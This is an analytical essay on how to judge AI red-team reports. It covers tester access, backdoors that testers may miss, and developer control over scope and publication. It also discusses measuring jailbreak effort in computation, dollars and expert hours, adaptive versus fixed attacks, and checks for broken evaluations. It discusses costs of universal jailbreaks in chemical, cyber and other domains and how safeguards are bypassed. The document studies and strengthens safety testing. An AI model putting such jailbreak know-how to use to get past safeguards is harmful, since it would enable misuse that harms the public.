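Even AL1 includes unguarded versions of the model, so "black-box access" in a report could mean a copy with every filter off or something close to an ordinary account. Testers with only the ordinary account may mistake refusals for inability and report a false negative, missing a capability the model has.

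Small samples also cause false negatives. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies, a tester who asks 1,000 times will miss it about 90 percent of the time. Query limits make such misses more likely. A tester who can see word probabilities can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for it to appear, but still has to know which answer to check.

To a tester with an ordinary account, an attack that almost got past the filter looks the same as one that had no chance. A tester who sees the filter's score can tell them apart and keep working on the one that came close. OpenAI and Anthropic have given government testers in Britain and the United States such scores, along with design details and known weaknesses.

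Some flaws may stay hidden however long testers query the model. One example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, because testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to type it. Charnock and colleagues argue that in such cases full information about the training data doesn't make up for a lack of access to the model's internals. Their evidence that testers find more with this "white-box" access comes from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried it on a closed model, so the benefit for leading commercial systems is still uncertain.

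Deep access can also reveal flaws that no customer could exploit, so a report needs to state what access each finding required. Failing to find a flaw with a full view of the defences is stronger evidence that they work than failing with a paid account. But the testers must also attack the version that customers will use. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testing early versions helps a developer learn about a model's basic risks, but later safeguards or improved abilities can make the findings obsolete.

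Developers have real reasons to limit access. A leaked account of a filter's weak points would help attackers, and word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues believe that temporary accounts, controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements can contain most of these risks, and that AL2 is "clearly within reach". They base this on practice in other industries and on what companies have already allowed, so their view is plausible for AL2 and more speculative for AL3. None of the companies they studied seemed to have given outsiders more than the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

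### Who pays, sets the scope and controls publication

A team with enough time, skill and access may still have reasons to search gently or report selectively. Testers who hope for another contract have an interest in pleasing the company that pays them. Paid work is still useful, since few experts would give the tutor's company two weeks for free, and a bounty reverses the incentive by paying testers to find flaws. Ahmad and colleagues note that early access to a model may give testers an advantage in their own research or business. Even unpaid testers may therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

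A company's control over the scope can do more harm than its paying the testers, because testers can honestly report finding nothing if the company leaves the weakest part of its system out of the exercise. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, since they know the model best, and outside testers then refine or widen the list. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, likewise says its members choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders. Under Common Criteria, by contrast, evaluators at the higher levels are expected to agree with an evaluation authority on how they will search for weaknesses.

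A company that can block publication can mislead readers even if every report it releases is accurate. Suppose any one team has a 70 percent chance of catching a flawed system. A company that hires one team to test that system will get a clean report 30 percent of the time. If it hires three teams that work independently and publishes only a clean report, it will get at least one it can publish 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, of the time. A reader who initially saw a 50 percent chance of a flaw should lower that to 23 percent after a clean report from a single team, but only to 40 percent if the company picked the report from three. The reader can't make this correction without knowing how many exercises the company commissioned.

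Developers have a good case for doing much of the testing themselves. Their teams know how they built the model and where earlier versions failed. They can start before they have anything to show outsiders, and when they find a flaw they can change the system and test it again. They can also use internal signals and the weights without the risk of sending them elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum adds that few outside organisations can do this work well, and concludes that outside assessment complements internal testing but can't replace it. It also wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary". That protects secrets, but if the developer decides what is necessary, outsiders may never learn about the part of the system they should have attacked.

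An internal team may therefore be more likely to find a flaw, but an outside team has less reason to keep quiet about it. When a developer reports a serious flaw in its own product, readers can usually believe it, because the company gains little by inventing one. Independence matters much more when the developer reports finding nothing. The company can partly remedy this by telling outside testers whether its private results contradict theirs. Charnock and colleagues record that OpenAI gave such an assurance to METR, an outside evaluator. METR did not have the underlying results, so it had to take the company's word.

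## How much effort it takes to break the system

Suppose a red team tests the chemistry tutor for 100 hours and gets past its filter in the sixth hour. The effort spent is 100 hours, but the effort needed to break the tutor is closer to six, at least for an attacker as skilled as the testers. The two are easy to confuse because both are measured in hours, but many hours of testing reflect well on the testers, while the tutor looks strong only if breaking it takes many hours. When the team finds nothing, the report contains only the effort spent, and readers have to estimate from it how much an attacker might need.

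Cryptographers have long rated systems by their work factor, the effort an adversary needs to breach them. A padlock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, so a thief who tries them one by one needs about 5,000 attempts on average. Whether that is enough depends on what the padlock protects and how long the thief can keep trying. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to classic works on cryptography and to Kerckhoffs' principle of 1883, that designers should assume the attacker knows how the system works. The paper argues that perfect robustness is unattainable for language models, so developers should aim to make attacks take more effort than they are worth.

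Guessing a padlock's combination might take 5,000 attempts, but a thief with bolt cutters can open it in a minute. Effort is even harder to estimate for a language model, because nobody can list all the ways to attack it. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the effort needed to break the system. To establish a lower bound, testers have to argue that the attacks they never tried wouldn't take less effort.

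### Counting computation

An attack success rate after a fixed number of queries is a poor measure of how much effort the attack took. If one model complies on the first query and another only on the tenth, the success rate after ten queries is 100 percent for both. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count the floating-point operations (FLOPs), or steps of arithmetic, that an attack uses. Running L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations, so a 250-token answer from a model with seven billion parameters takes about 3.5 trillion, or 3.5 teraFLOPs. The count also includes the operations used by any helper model that writes the next attempt, any calculation that improves it, and the judge.

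In one set of experiments, each attack on a harmful request continued until it succeeded or had used ten queries. For each budget up to ten queries, the researchers recorded the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded (the risk) and the average computation used per request. Plotting risk against computation gives a risk-compute curve, which rises steeply at the left if the model can be broken with little computation.

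Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise each curve with two numbers. Compute to 50 percent risk is the average computation used at the smallest budget where the attack succeeds on at least half the requests. If it never does, the value is infinite. Average efficiency is meant to show how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation over the whole run. They define it as the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of computation. That would give the curve's average height, which has no unit, but they report results in risk per teraFLOP, so they presumably divided by computation once more. Average efficiency is useful when an attack never reaches 50 percent. Two attacks on one version of the open model Tulu 3 both fell short, so both had an infinite compute to 50 percent risk, but one was seven times as efficient as the other.

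Two models can have similar attack success rates even when one takes more computation to break. In a test of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, the attack used a second model to rewrite each request after a refusal. After ten queries, it had succeeded on 99 percent of requests to the version with 0.5 billion parameters and 97 percent of requests to the version with 7 billion. But reaching 50 percent risk took 15.5 teraFLOPs on the small model and 38.9 on the large one, about two and a half times as much.

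Some of that difference comes from model size rather than safeguards. Each token takes 14 times as much computation on the larger model, so it would look harder to break even if attacks succeeded after the same number of queries. The problem is more serious for an attack that uses the target's gradients, because most of its computation goes to running the target. For that attack, compute to 50 percent risk rose twentyfold, from 20.0 to 399.7 teraFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues treat this as real resistance, and the success rate did fall from 99 to 73 percent, but much of the increase in compute is probably due to running a bigger model.

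The totals also warrant caution, because by the paper's formula, one pass through its judge at the stated input length would take about 32 teraFLOPs, more than the total of 15.5 teraFLOPs reported for the small model. The ordering of the models is probably more reliable than the amounts.

An attacker who can choose will use the working attack that needs the least compute. On the larger Qwen2.5 model, that was a set of ready-made templates, which reached 50 percent risk at 22.8 teraFLOPs. A red team that tried only the gradient-based attack would have overestimated the compute needed to break the model by a factor of about 17. Which of two models is harder to break can also depend on the attack. Extra safety training on another model, Qwen3-4B, raised the compute needed for the rewriting attack from 31.3 to 44.8 teraFLOPs. But under the gradient-based attack, the original never reached 50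 percent risk within ten queries, while the version with extra training reached it at 189 teraFLOPs. For that version, the compute needed for the template attack also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm.

None of these amounts of effort would deter an attacker. A full run of the rewriting attack, with 200 requests and up to ten queries each, took between half an hour and an hour on a single graphics card, or at most about 18 seconds per request. If one version of a model takes two and a half times as long to break as another, that may help a developer choose between them, but a difference of seconds doesn't matter in practice to an attacker.

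### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has tried to estimate how much money it takes to break a model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes its tests of four commercial models (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5). The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine in more than 100 million valid ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

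Each attack then went through up to three rounds in each of five domains. To advance, it had to work on at least 4 of 8 harmful requests in the first round and at least 12 of 24 new ones in the second. Attacks that passed both were tested on the domain's full set of 72 requests, and those that worked on at least 75 percent counted as universal jailbreaks.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 were for Gemini. Neither set contained one for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the two older models FAR.AI had tested two weeks earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

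FAR.AI publishes two kinds of dollar figure that are easy to confuse. One is the average cost of finding a jailbreak by random search (total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found), which is $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The other is the modeled cost to an attacker who stops after finding one jailbreak.

The imagined attacker takes candidates from the pool in random order and screens each on 8 requests. An attack that really works on 75 percent of requests will pass this screen, by getting at least 4 answers, about 97 percent of the time. One that works on 25 percent will pass about 11 percent of the time. The attacker then tests each survivor on more requests, up to a total of 103, and stops at the first one that works on at least 75 percent. The number 103 comes from a standard calculation of the sample needed to tell a true rate of 85 percent from one of 75 percent. It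 exists only in the cost model, as the experiment had just 72 requests per domain. If s is the share of candidates that pass the screen, the expected cost is

price per attempt × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × candidates tried per success × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose that each attempt costs 2 cents, 10 percent of candidates pass the screen, and 1 in 50 passes both tests. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate, which costs 35 cents, so going through 50 candidates costs $17.50. If the correction for near-duplicates is a factor of 2, the estimate becomes $35. The full model also gives less weight to weaker candidates, with no weight for an attack that works on half the requests or fewer and full weight only for one that works on at least 90 percent.

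| Modelled cost of one universal jailbreak | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

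An attacker who skipped the screen and gave every candidate the full test would pay far more, $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini in the domains where a jailbreak turned up. Random search found no biology jailbreak even for Grok and Gemini, which a buyer who saw only a model's overall score would miss.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, an average, as the price of breaking Grok in cyber, which it calls the model's weakest domain. The modelled cost is $206, the highest among the four domains in which Grok broke, so by that measure cyber is not Grok's weakest domain.

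An attacker who needs only one jailbreak and tries candidates in random order should expect to spend about the average effort per jailbreak, because the first success takes about as much effort, on average, as each later one. The modelled figure is higher mainly because of its other assumptions, including the correction for near-duplicates.

That correction compares the building blocks of the successful attacks. If ten equally good attacks have no distinguishing parts in common, they count as ten and the factor is 1. If all ten are copies of one idea, they count as one and the factor is 10. Timm and colleagues reason that a model with ten separate weaknesses is more exposed than a model with one weakness found ten times. That is true, and it matters to the developer, who has ten things to fix instead of one. But the correction is harder to justify in an estimate of the attacker's effort.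 If 2 percent of the pool works, a random searcher needs about 50 draws to reach the first success, whether or not the successes resemble each other. The correction therefore probably overstates the effort such an attacker needs.

The estimated cost fell when Timm and colleagues raised the bar for a universal jailbreak above 75 percent, which is another sign that the modelled price reflects more than how hard a jailbreak is to find. Jailbreaks that meet a stricter bar are rarer and should cost more to find, but the calculation needs fewer test requests to confirm them, and that saving outweighs the extra cost of finding them. Attackers who were content to try an attack on a handful of requests before using it would avoid most of the cost of confirmation.

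The definition of a break matters even more when people disagree about what counts as one. SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that Anthropic disputed a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after its launch. If that claim had met the definition, the model would have taken very little effort to break, whatever FAR.AI's later tests found.

The ranking of the models is much more reliable than the prices. It stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the screen, the bar and the size of the confirmation test. They also used the same attacks on every model, so Grok and Gemini were very probably easier to break with these methods than the other two.

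### What the $14,200 bound covers

When a model survives every attack, there is no success rate to put into the formula, so Timm and colleagues use the rule of three. With no successes in 1,000 random candidates, the true rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would need at least 333 candidates on average. At roughly $43 per candidate, that comes to $14,200.

The bound depends directly on how much effort the testers put in. If FAR.AI had tested 10,000 random candidates on Fable 5 and found nothing, the bound would have been about $142,000 for the same model. The bound also doesn't differ between targets. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol get the same figure in all five domains, as do Grok and Gemini in biology, even though the models' prices differ and their strength may differ greatly.

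According to the report, FAR.AI is 95 percent confident that if a jailbreak exists, an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200 to find it. The calculation doesn't support that, because it sets a minimum only for the average cost, and some attackers would get lucky and spend less. If the success rate were at the limit of 3 in 1,000, about one attacker in ten would find a jailbreak for $1,500 or less, and nearly two-thirds would find one before spending $14,200. The announcement is worded more carefully, with an estimate that an attacker would likely need over $14,000 to find one "in this way".

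Even as an average, the published bound of $14,200 may be too high for an attacker who screens candidates. An attacker who drops hopeless candidates after 8 attempts should pay much less than one who always makes 103, but the bound is the same for both. If nearly every candidate fails the screen, as seems likely for Fable 5, scaling the bound from 103 attempts to 8 gives about $1,100.

The effort needed to break a model depends heavily on who is searching. The expert's set of attacks was half the size of the random one, and its success rate per attack was about 12 times higher on Grok and 26 times higher on Gemini. To break Grok, a random searcher would need to try about 16 candidates, while someone choosing like the expert would need one or two. For Gemini, the figures are about 56 and two. The expert wasn't tailoring attacks to a particular model and had to spread them evenly over 23 basic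 approaches, so a determined specialist could probably do better.

None of the expert's 500 attacks produced a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, at most about 6 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. At the same price per candidate, an attacker who chose as well as the expert would therefore expect to spend at least about half of $14,200 to find one that works. I expect a random search to do worse than that on these models, as it did on the others.

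All of this concerns attacks that the tester writes in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the target, because running them across the whole study would have cost too much. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The omission matters most for the models that got the best results, because Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which used automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests, found that fixed methods of disguising a request were almost completely ineffective against both models, and that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining weaknesses. The $14,200 for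 Fable 5 is therefore the cost of searching with the kind of attack that the model resists best.

### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute measures the effort needed to break a system by how long the work takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse by finding and applying a publicly known universal jailbreak. The later model took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new jailbreak.

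The 40-fold increase is good news for the developer, but it compares looking up an attack on the earlier model with discovering one on the later model. If somebody published the new jailbreak, the expert might also break the later model in 10 minutes, until its developer fixed it.

The exact ratio is also uncertain because it compares only one time for each model. If finding a jailbreak were as much a matter of luck as drawing from FAR.AI's pool, the 95 percent interval for the ratio would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. Expert work is surely less random than that, and the need for a new attack is separate evidence that the later model was harder to break, so "much longer" is a safer conclusion than "40 times".

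Times vary just as widely among recent models. Davies, who works at the Institute, reports that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer that publishes only its time for biology may therefore make the whole system seem much harder to break than it is. Between providers, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. The Institute found that all these differences in time depended mostly on how much developers had invested in safeguards, and hardly at all on how capable the model was.

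According to OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, the Institute's testers needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The model, the domain and possibly the testers differed from those behind the earlier 7-hour result, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether progress has stalled.

All 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks on the same model failed a few months later. OpenAI had changed the safeguards in the meantime, so the two results don't contradict each other. The Institute couldn't check whether the changes worked because the version it received for that purpose had a configuration problem. FAR.AI's attacks might well have failed on the earlier version too, and an expert might well have still been able to break the later one in a day. Six hours of an expert's work would cost $14,200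 only if the expert charged almost $2,400 an hour.

Davies calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric", partly because the testers change. His team has spent two years breaking models and develops better methods as the safeguards improve. If a model takes six hours to break this year and its successor takes six hours next year, the successor may be much stronger. The hours also leave out the team's two years of practice. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a comparable attack, but it gives no figure. The company needs that figure for the chemistry tutor because the assumed attacker is a novice.

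### Hours, computation or dollars

Hours of testers' time are a suitable measure of effort for attacks that depend on human ideas, and these attacks still seem to be the ones that break the best-defended models. Hours are hard to compare between teams because testers' skills differ so much.

Measurements of computation are easier to reproduce. Two laboratories that run the same automated attack on the same open model should get similar counts, even on different hardware. But the formula for computation requires the number of parameters, which developers of commercial models usually keep secret, and it leaves out the work of the people who designed the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues also note that it does not account for practical limits such as memory and delays.

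Dollars can in principle combine the other two, so they are the natural unit for comparing an attack with an attacker's budget. In practice, FAR.AI counts the price of queries and leaves out wages and the work of building its toolkit. The announcement says that its figures describe an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and aren't market prices. The figures also depend on what model providers charge. If Google halved its prices for Gemini, the cost to break Gemini would halve too, without any change to its safeguards.

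In mid-2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks that does not set a unit for effort. Two of its four scores concern effort. "Discoverability" is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and "ease of weaponization" is how much work and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Like the smartcard evaluators, Anthropic scores discovery and reuse separately and then adds the scores. A technique gets the lowest discoverability score if a trusted person found it and kept it secret. That may be right for judging the immediate danger, but readers can learn little from the score about how long the next person would need to find the same flaw.

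An outside attacker also has to avoid getting caught. Screening 333 candidates on eight requests each would mean sending almost 2,700 harmful requests, nearly all of which a strong model would refuse. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross its thresholds for cyber risk and may suspend or ban them, so an attacker with one paid subscription might lose access long before running out of money. FAR.AI's prices don't include the cost of replacing those accounts.

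## Whether the attacks were suited to the target

FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 and the AI Security Institute's figure of seven hours both depend on which attacks the testers used, so a reader has to judge the attacks separately from the effort.

A good method starts from a hypothesis about how this target could fail. The chemistry tutor's filter checks each answer before the student sees it, so a tester might suspect that it misses harm that builds up over several messages. The tester tries an attack of that kind and, if it fails, uses how it failed to decide what to try next. An adaptive attack is one that testers design with knowledge of the defence and revise as it fails.

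The method should also be at least as strong as what the threat model's attacker would use. The tutor's assumed attacker is an amateur, but an amateur can download other people's attacks or ask a coding agent to write a program. Academic researchers often set a higher standard. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) asks evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who knows how the defence works and spends as long as necessary. That standard suits a claim that nobody can break a defence, but it is stricter than the tutor's company needs if the company claims only that amateurs will fail.

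### A hundred hours of fixed prompts

Suppose the tutor's filter misses harm spread over several messages. An engineer spends 100 hours running 20,000 published prompts, each a single message, and the filter blocks them all. None of those prompts could have exposed the flaw, so the engineer's detection probability for it is zero, and would still be zero after another 100 hours of such prompts.

A second tester has six hours. In the first, she notices that refusals take as long to arrive as full answers, which suggests that the tutor writes an answer and the filter then blocks it. She spends two hours using harmless text to learn what triggers the filter, and three building an attack that runs over several messages. Suppose this gives her a 40 percent chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If the prior probability of the flaw was 50 percent, her null result lowers it to about 38 percent,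 while the engineer's leaves it at 50 percent.

The fixed prompts are still useful because they take little effort to run, amateurs will probably try them first, and a tutor that fails them needs immediate repair. But people developed them against older systems, and the prompts may fail on a new one for reasons that have little to do with its strength. Adding more of them helps very little when failures are rare. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion times. Someone who works out where the failure is likely to be can do far better.

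### Defences that passed their designers' tests

The best-documented evidence that the choice of attack matters comes from research, much of it from 2018 to 2020, on image classifiers, which are programs that name what is in a picture. An attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the program give the wrong name. The usual attack follows the gradient, taking many small steps in the direction that most increases the program's error. Designers tested their defences with this attack, saw it fail and concluded that the defences worked.

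*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless for finding weaknesses but did not remove the weaknesses. With attacks that worked around this, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They could not refute the claims for the remaining two defences, both of which trained the classifier on attacked images. Because even well-chosen attacks don't break every defence, surviving one is real evidence of strength.

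Designers responded by adopting adaptive attacks. Almost none used them in 2017 and about a third did in 2018, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then got past all 13 defences they chose from leading conferences. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original tests. A common mistake in those tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show how often published defences fail. But they reported on every defence they chose. The designers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the remaining one did not reply.

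The same pattern has appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences, with attack success rates above 90 percent for most of them. The original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority of these defences.

Nicholas Carlini worked on all three studies and Florian Tramèr on two. Much of this record therefore comes from a small group of unusually skilled attackers. The flaws are real, but an average red team might not have found them, even with the right approach.

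AI agents may now be able to automate adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could, because each defence needed its own analysis. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with full access to a safeguard model designed attacks that succeeded on up to 80 percent of test requests, compared with at most 50 percent for existing methods. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum for testing any defence. If agents can design adaptive attacks, a red team has less excuse for running only fixed prompts.

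An attack that is adaptive against one defence is just a fixed attack when testers replay it against another, which can distort comparisons. *RATION* (2026) proposes an access-control system for AI agents. Its researchers tuned attacks against their own system, then replayed them unchanged on rival defences, and they acknowledge that the rivals may therefore be weaker than they look. That bias favours the rivals, so a reader can still give some credit to any lead RATION has over them. In *APEX* (2026), which concerns another defence for agents, the researchers tuned each attack separately against every defence they compared. This takes more work but gives a much fairer ranking.

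Knowing about a defence also isn't enough to make an attack strong. One of the attacks on RATION used a description of the system but stayed fixed, and it succeeded less often than the benchmark's ready-made attacks. The researchers suggest this may be because the ready-made attacks had already gone through many rounds of refinement against another agent.

### Results that a working test would not produce

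Readers usually can't rerun an exercise, but they can look for results that suggest the test was broken. Carlini and colleagues recommend many checks for image classifiers, and several also apply to red-team reports.

The most useful check is a positive control, a test of the attack on a target known to be weak. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the real target is no evidence that the target is strong. Testers can attack an undefended copy, a defence that others have already broken, or a system they have weakened on purpose. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) altered 13 published defences so that each certainly contained a weakness, then ran the original attacks on the altered versions. In 11 of the 13 cases, the attack did too poorly to pass the test. One attack found the planted weakness only 4 percent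 of the time because a wrong setting changed how the classifier behaved during the test. After they corrected the setting and lengthened the attack, the unaltered defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60 percent to 1 percent or less.

A control has to exercise the system's protections. Another of the 13 defences relied on a detector that rejected suspicious images, but its designers had tested the defence with an attack that ignored the detector. When Zimmermann and colleagues built an attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector, accuracy fell from 99 percent to below 12 percent. Likewise, an unguarded copy of the chemistry tutor can confirm that the requests and the judge work, but not that the testers know how to get past a filter. The company could check that by giving them a copy whose filter has a hole that only the company knows about.

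The control must also be hard enough that a flawed evaluation fails it. Two flawed evaluations passed the test that Zimmermann and colleagues devised. In one, random guessing found the planted weakness more than 75 percent of the time, so finding it did not show that the attack was good. In the other, the designers ran a sound attack with the wrong goal, and it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes.

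Giving an attack a larger budget should not make it less successful, because the attacker could always stop early. Suppose the tutor's testers get answers to 18 of 40 requests with ten attempts per request, but to only 6 of 40 in a separate run with fifty. Something probably went wrong in the second run, such as the company blocking the testers' account halfway through. A fall from 18 to 16 could easily be chance, since chatbots vary their answers. This comparison works only on separate runs. If a report counts the requests answered within the first ten and first fifty attempts of the same run, the second count can't be lower than the first, however bad the attack is.

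Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the length of an attack to see whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the testers stopped before the attack had reached its limit, and the report should present the success rate as a minimum.

An attack without limits should eventually succeed. An attacker who can change every pixel can turn any picture plain grey, so if a classifier still names the original correctly, the test must contain an error. The equivalent for a language model is less exact. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, examined an attack that directly alters the numbers representing a prompt's words, which a user typing into a chat window can't do. The designers of circuit breakers, a form of safety training, had reported that this attack succeeded only 15.7 percent of the time on one model and 9.6 percent on another. Schwinn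 and Geisler thought this suspiciously low for such a powerful attack. They raised the rates to 57.2 and 51.7 percent with better search settings and a better starting point, then to 100 percent on both models by judging twenty answers per request.

The last increase came partly from giving the attack more chances to count as a success, so the first and last figures aren't strictly comparable. But the original test had clearly missed a lot. For the tutor, the nearest equivalent would be to remove the filter and retrain the model to comply. If requests still failed, the attack might be broken, or the model might not know any dangerous chemistry.

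### An attack that did better with less access

More access should never make the best attack worse, because an attacker can ignore the extra information. Athalye and colleagues checked this for a defence called thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, in which case the attacker can't use the gradient to tell which way to change the pixel.

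The defence's designers had combined it with training on attacked images. They tested the result with their own attack, which used full access to the target, and with attacks taken from a different model and applied without any access to the target.

| Attack | Images still named correctly |
|---|---|
| Designers' attack, with full access | 80% |
| Attacks borrowed from another model | 67% |
| Attack by Athalye and colleagues, with full access | 30% |

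The designers' own two results for thermometer encoding were enough to show that their full-access attack was weak. Accuracy was 80 percent under that attack but 67 percent under attacks borrowed from the other model. An attacker with full access could also have used the borrowed attacks, so accuracy under the best attack could not be above 67 percent. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding's jumps to work out which way to change the image, but still attacked the real defence. Accuracy fell to 30 percent. With the same training but no thermometer encoding, accuracy under attack is about 50 percent, so the encoding had made the classifier easier to attack.

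In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests of the larger Qwen2.5 model, the gradient-based attack also succeeded less often than one that only read the model's replies. Gradient-based attacks on text are often weaker than good rewording, so this doesn't necessarily indicate a programming error. A report's assessment of the target should therefore be based on the target's worst result under any attack.

Even expert reviewers can miss such warning signs. SABRE, another defence for classifiers, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. Its designers reported that its accuracy on one set of recordings was 83.57 percent normally and 95.68 percent under attack. An attack that improves the target's performance is almost certainly faulty. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found an error in the test code, changed one line, lengthened the attack and reduced accuracy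 to zero. He also gave GPT-4 parts of the SABRE paper and the 2019 checklist, and it identified the higher accuracy under attack and another impossible result.

Passing these checks doesn't make a method good. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues complain that researchers had begun to treat five of the warning signs as a complete test, although some faulty evaluations show none of them. Carlini and colleagues had warned against using their own list this way, because useless defences can satisfy every item and some of the strongest known defences fail some.

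### Tools, prompts and surrounding software

Testers can have the right idea about a weakness and still miss it because their tools are too simple. For capability elicitation, UK AISI lists techniques such as prompts that encourage a model to plan, access to a command line or the internet, and choosing the best of several answers. Testers can also place the model inside a harness, a program that guides it through a long task.

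OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives examples of how much the set-up matters. GPT-5.5 did better on long computer-security tasks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of it. In a UK AISI test of similar tasks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at 100 million. When performance is still rising, OpenAI recommends reporting the score as performance under that set-up, not as the limit of the model's ability.

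The harness can strengthen an attack on safeguards too. When the Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the jailbreak automatically throughout long tasks. A team that typed prompts only into a chat window might have found the same weakness and judged it much less serious.

OpenAI argues that the right set-up depends on the claim being tested. Testers who want to know what a model can do should give it the best tools a capable user would have. Those comparing models should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. Those testing safeguards should use the strongest attack the relevant adversary could credibly mount. OpenAI adds that too large a budget can exaggerate the danger. A developer has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is correct if the report is only about amateur attackers. OpenAI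 also asks outside evaluators to run its models in Codex at least once as a baseline. That would prevent some very weak tests, but it would also make OpenAI's product part of the standard.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to record each change to a prompt or setting, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also recommends reading transcripts of failed runs, since a model may have misunderstood the task or refused in a way that doesn't show in the totals, and checking that the provider is serving a full-strength version of the model.

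The guidance explicitly excludes red-teaming, and not all of it applies there. The network recommends preregistration, which means choosing and approving the experiments before testing starts. Red-teamers choose each adaptive attack based on the last, so they can't plan every one beforehand. They can still decide in advance what will count as a success and when they will stop.

The network also recommends tuning prompts on 70 to 80 percent of the test items and reporting results only on the rest. This rule matters little when a red team finds nothing, but it matters when testers claim that a jailbreak is universal. In the tutor's original exercise, one disguise worked on 34 of 40 requests, or 85 percent. If the tester had adjusted the disguise to work on those same requests, that rate would probably overstate how well it works on new ones. The tester could have developed it on 30 requests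 and reported how it did on the other 10. Even if it did poorly on those 10, the company would still need to fix the flaw behind the earlier successes.

### Whether ingenuity shows in a report

Cleverness is hard to measure, but it usually leaves evidence, such as a record of failed attempts. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that adaptive testing stayed poor partly because earlier papers showed only the final, successful attack and left out how the researchers had found it and what else they had tried. The 2020 paper therefore describes the work in order, from a first reading of each defence, through the researchers' guesses about its weak points, to the attack that succeeded.

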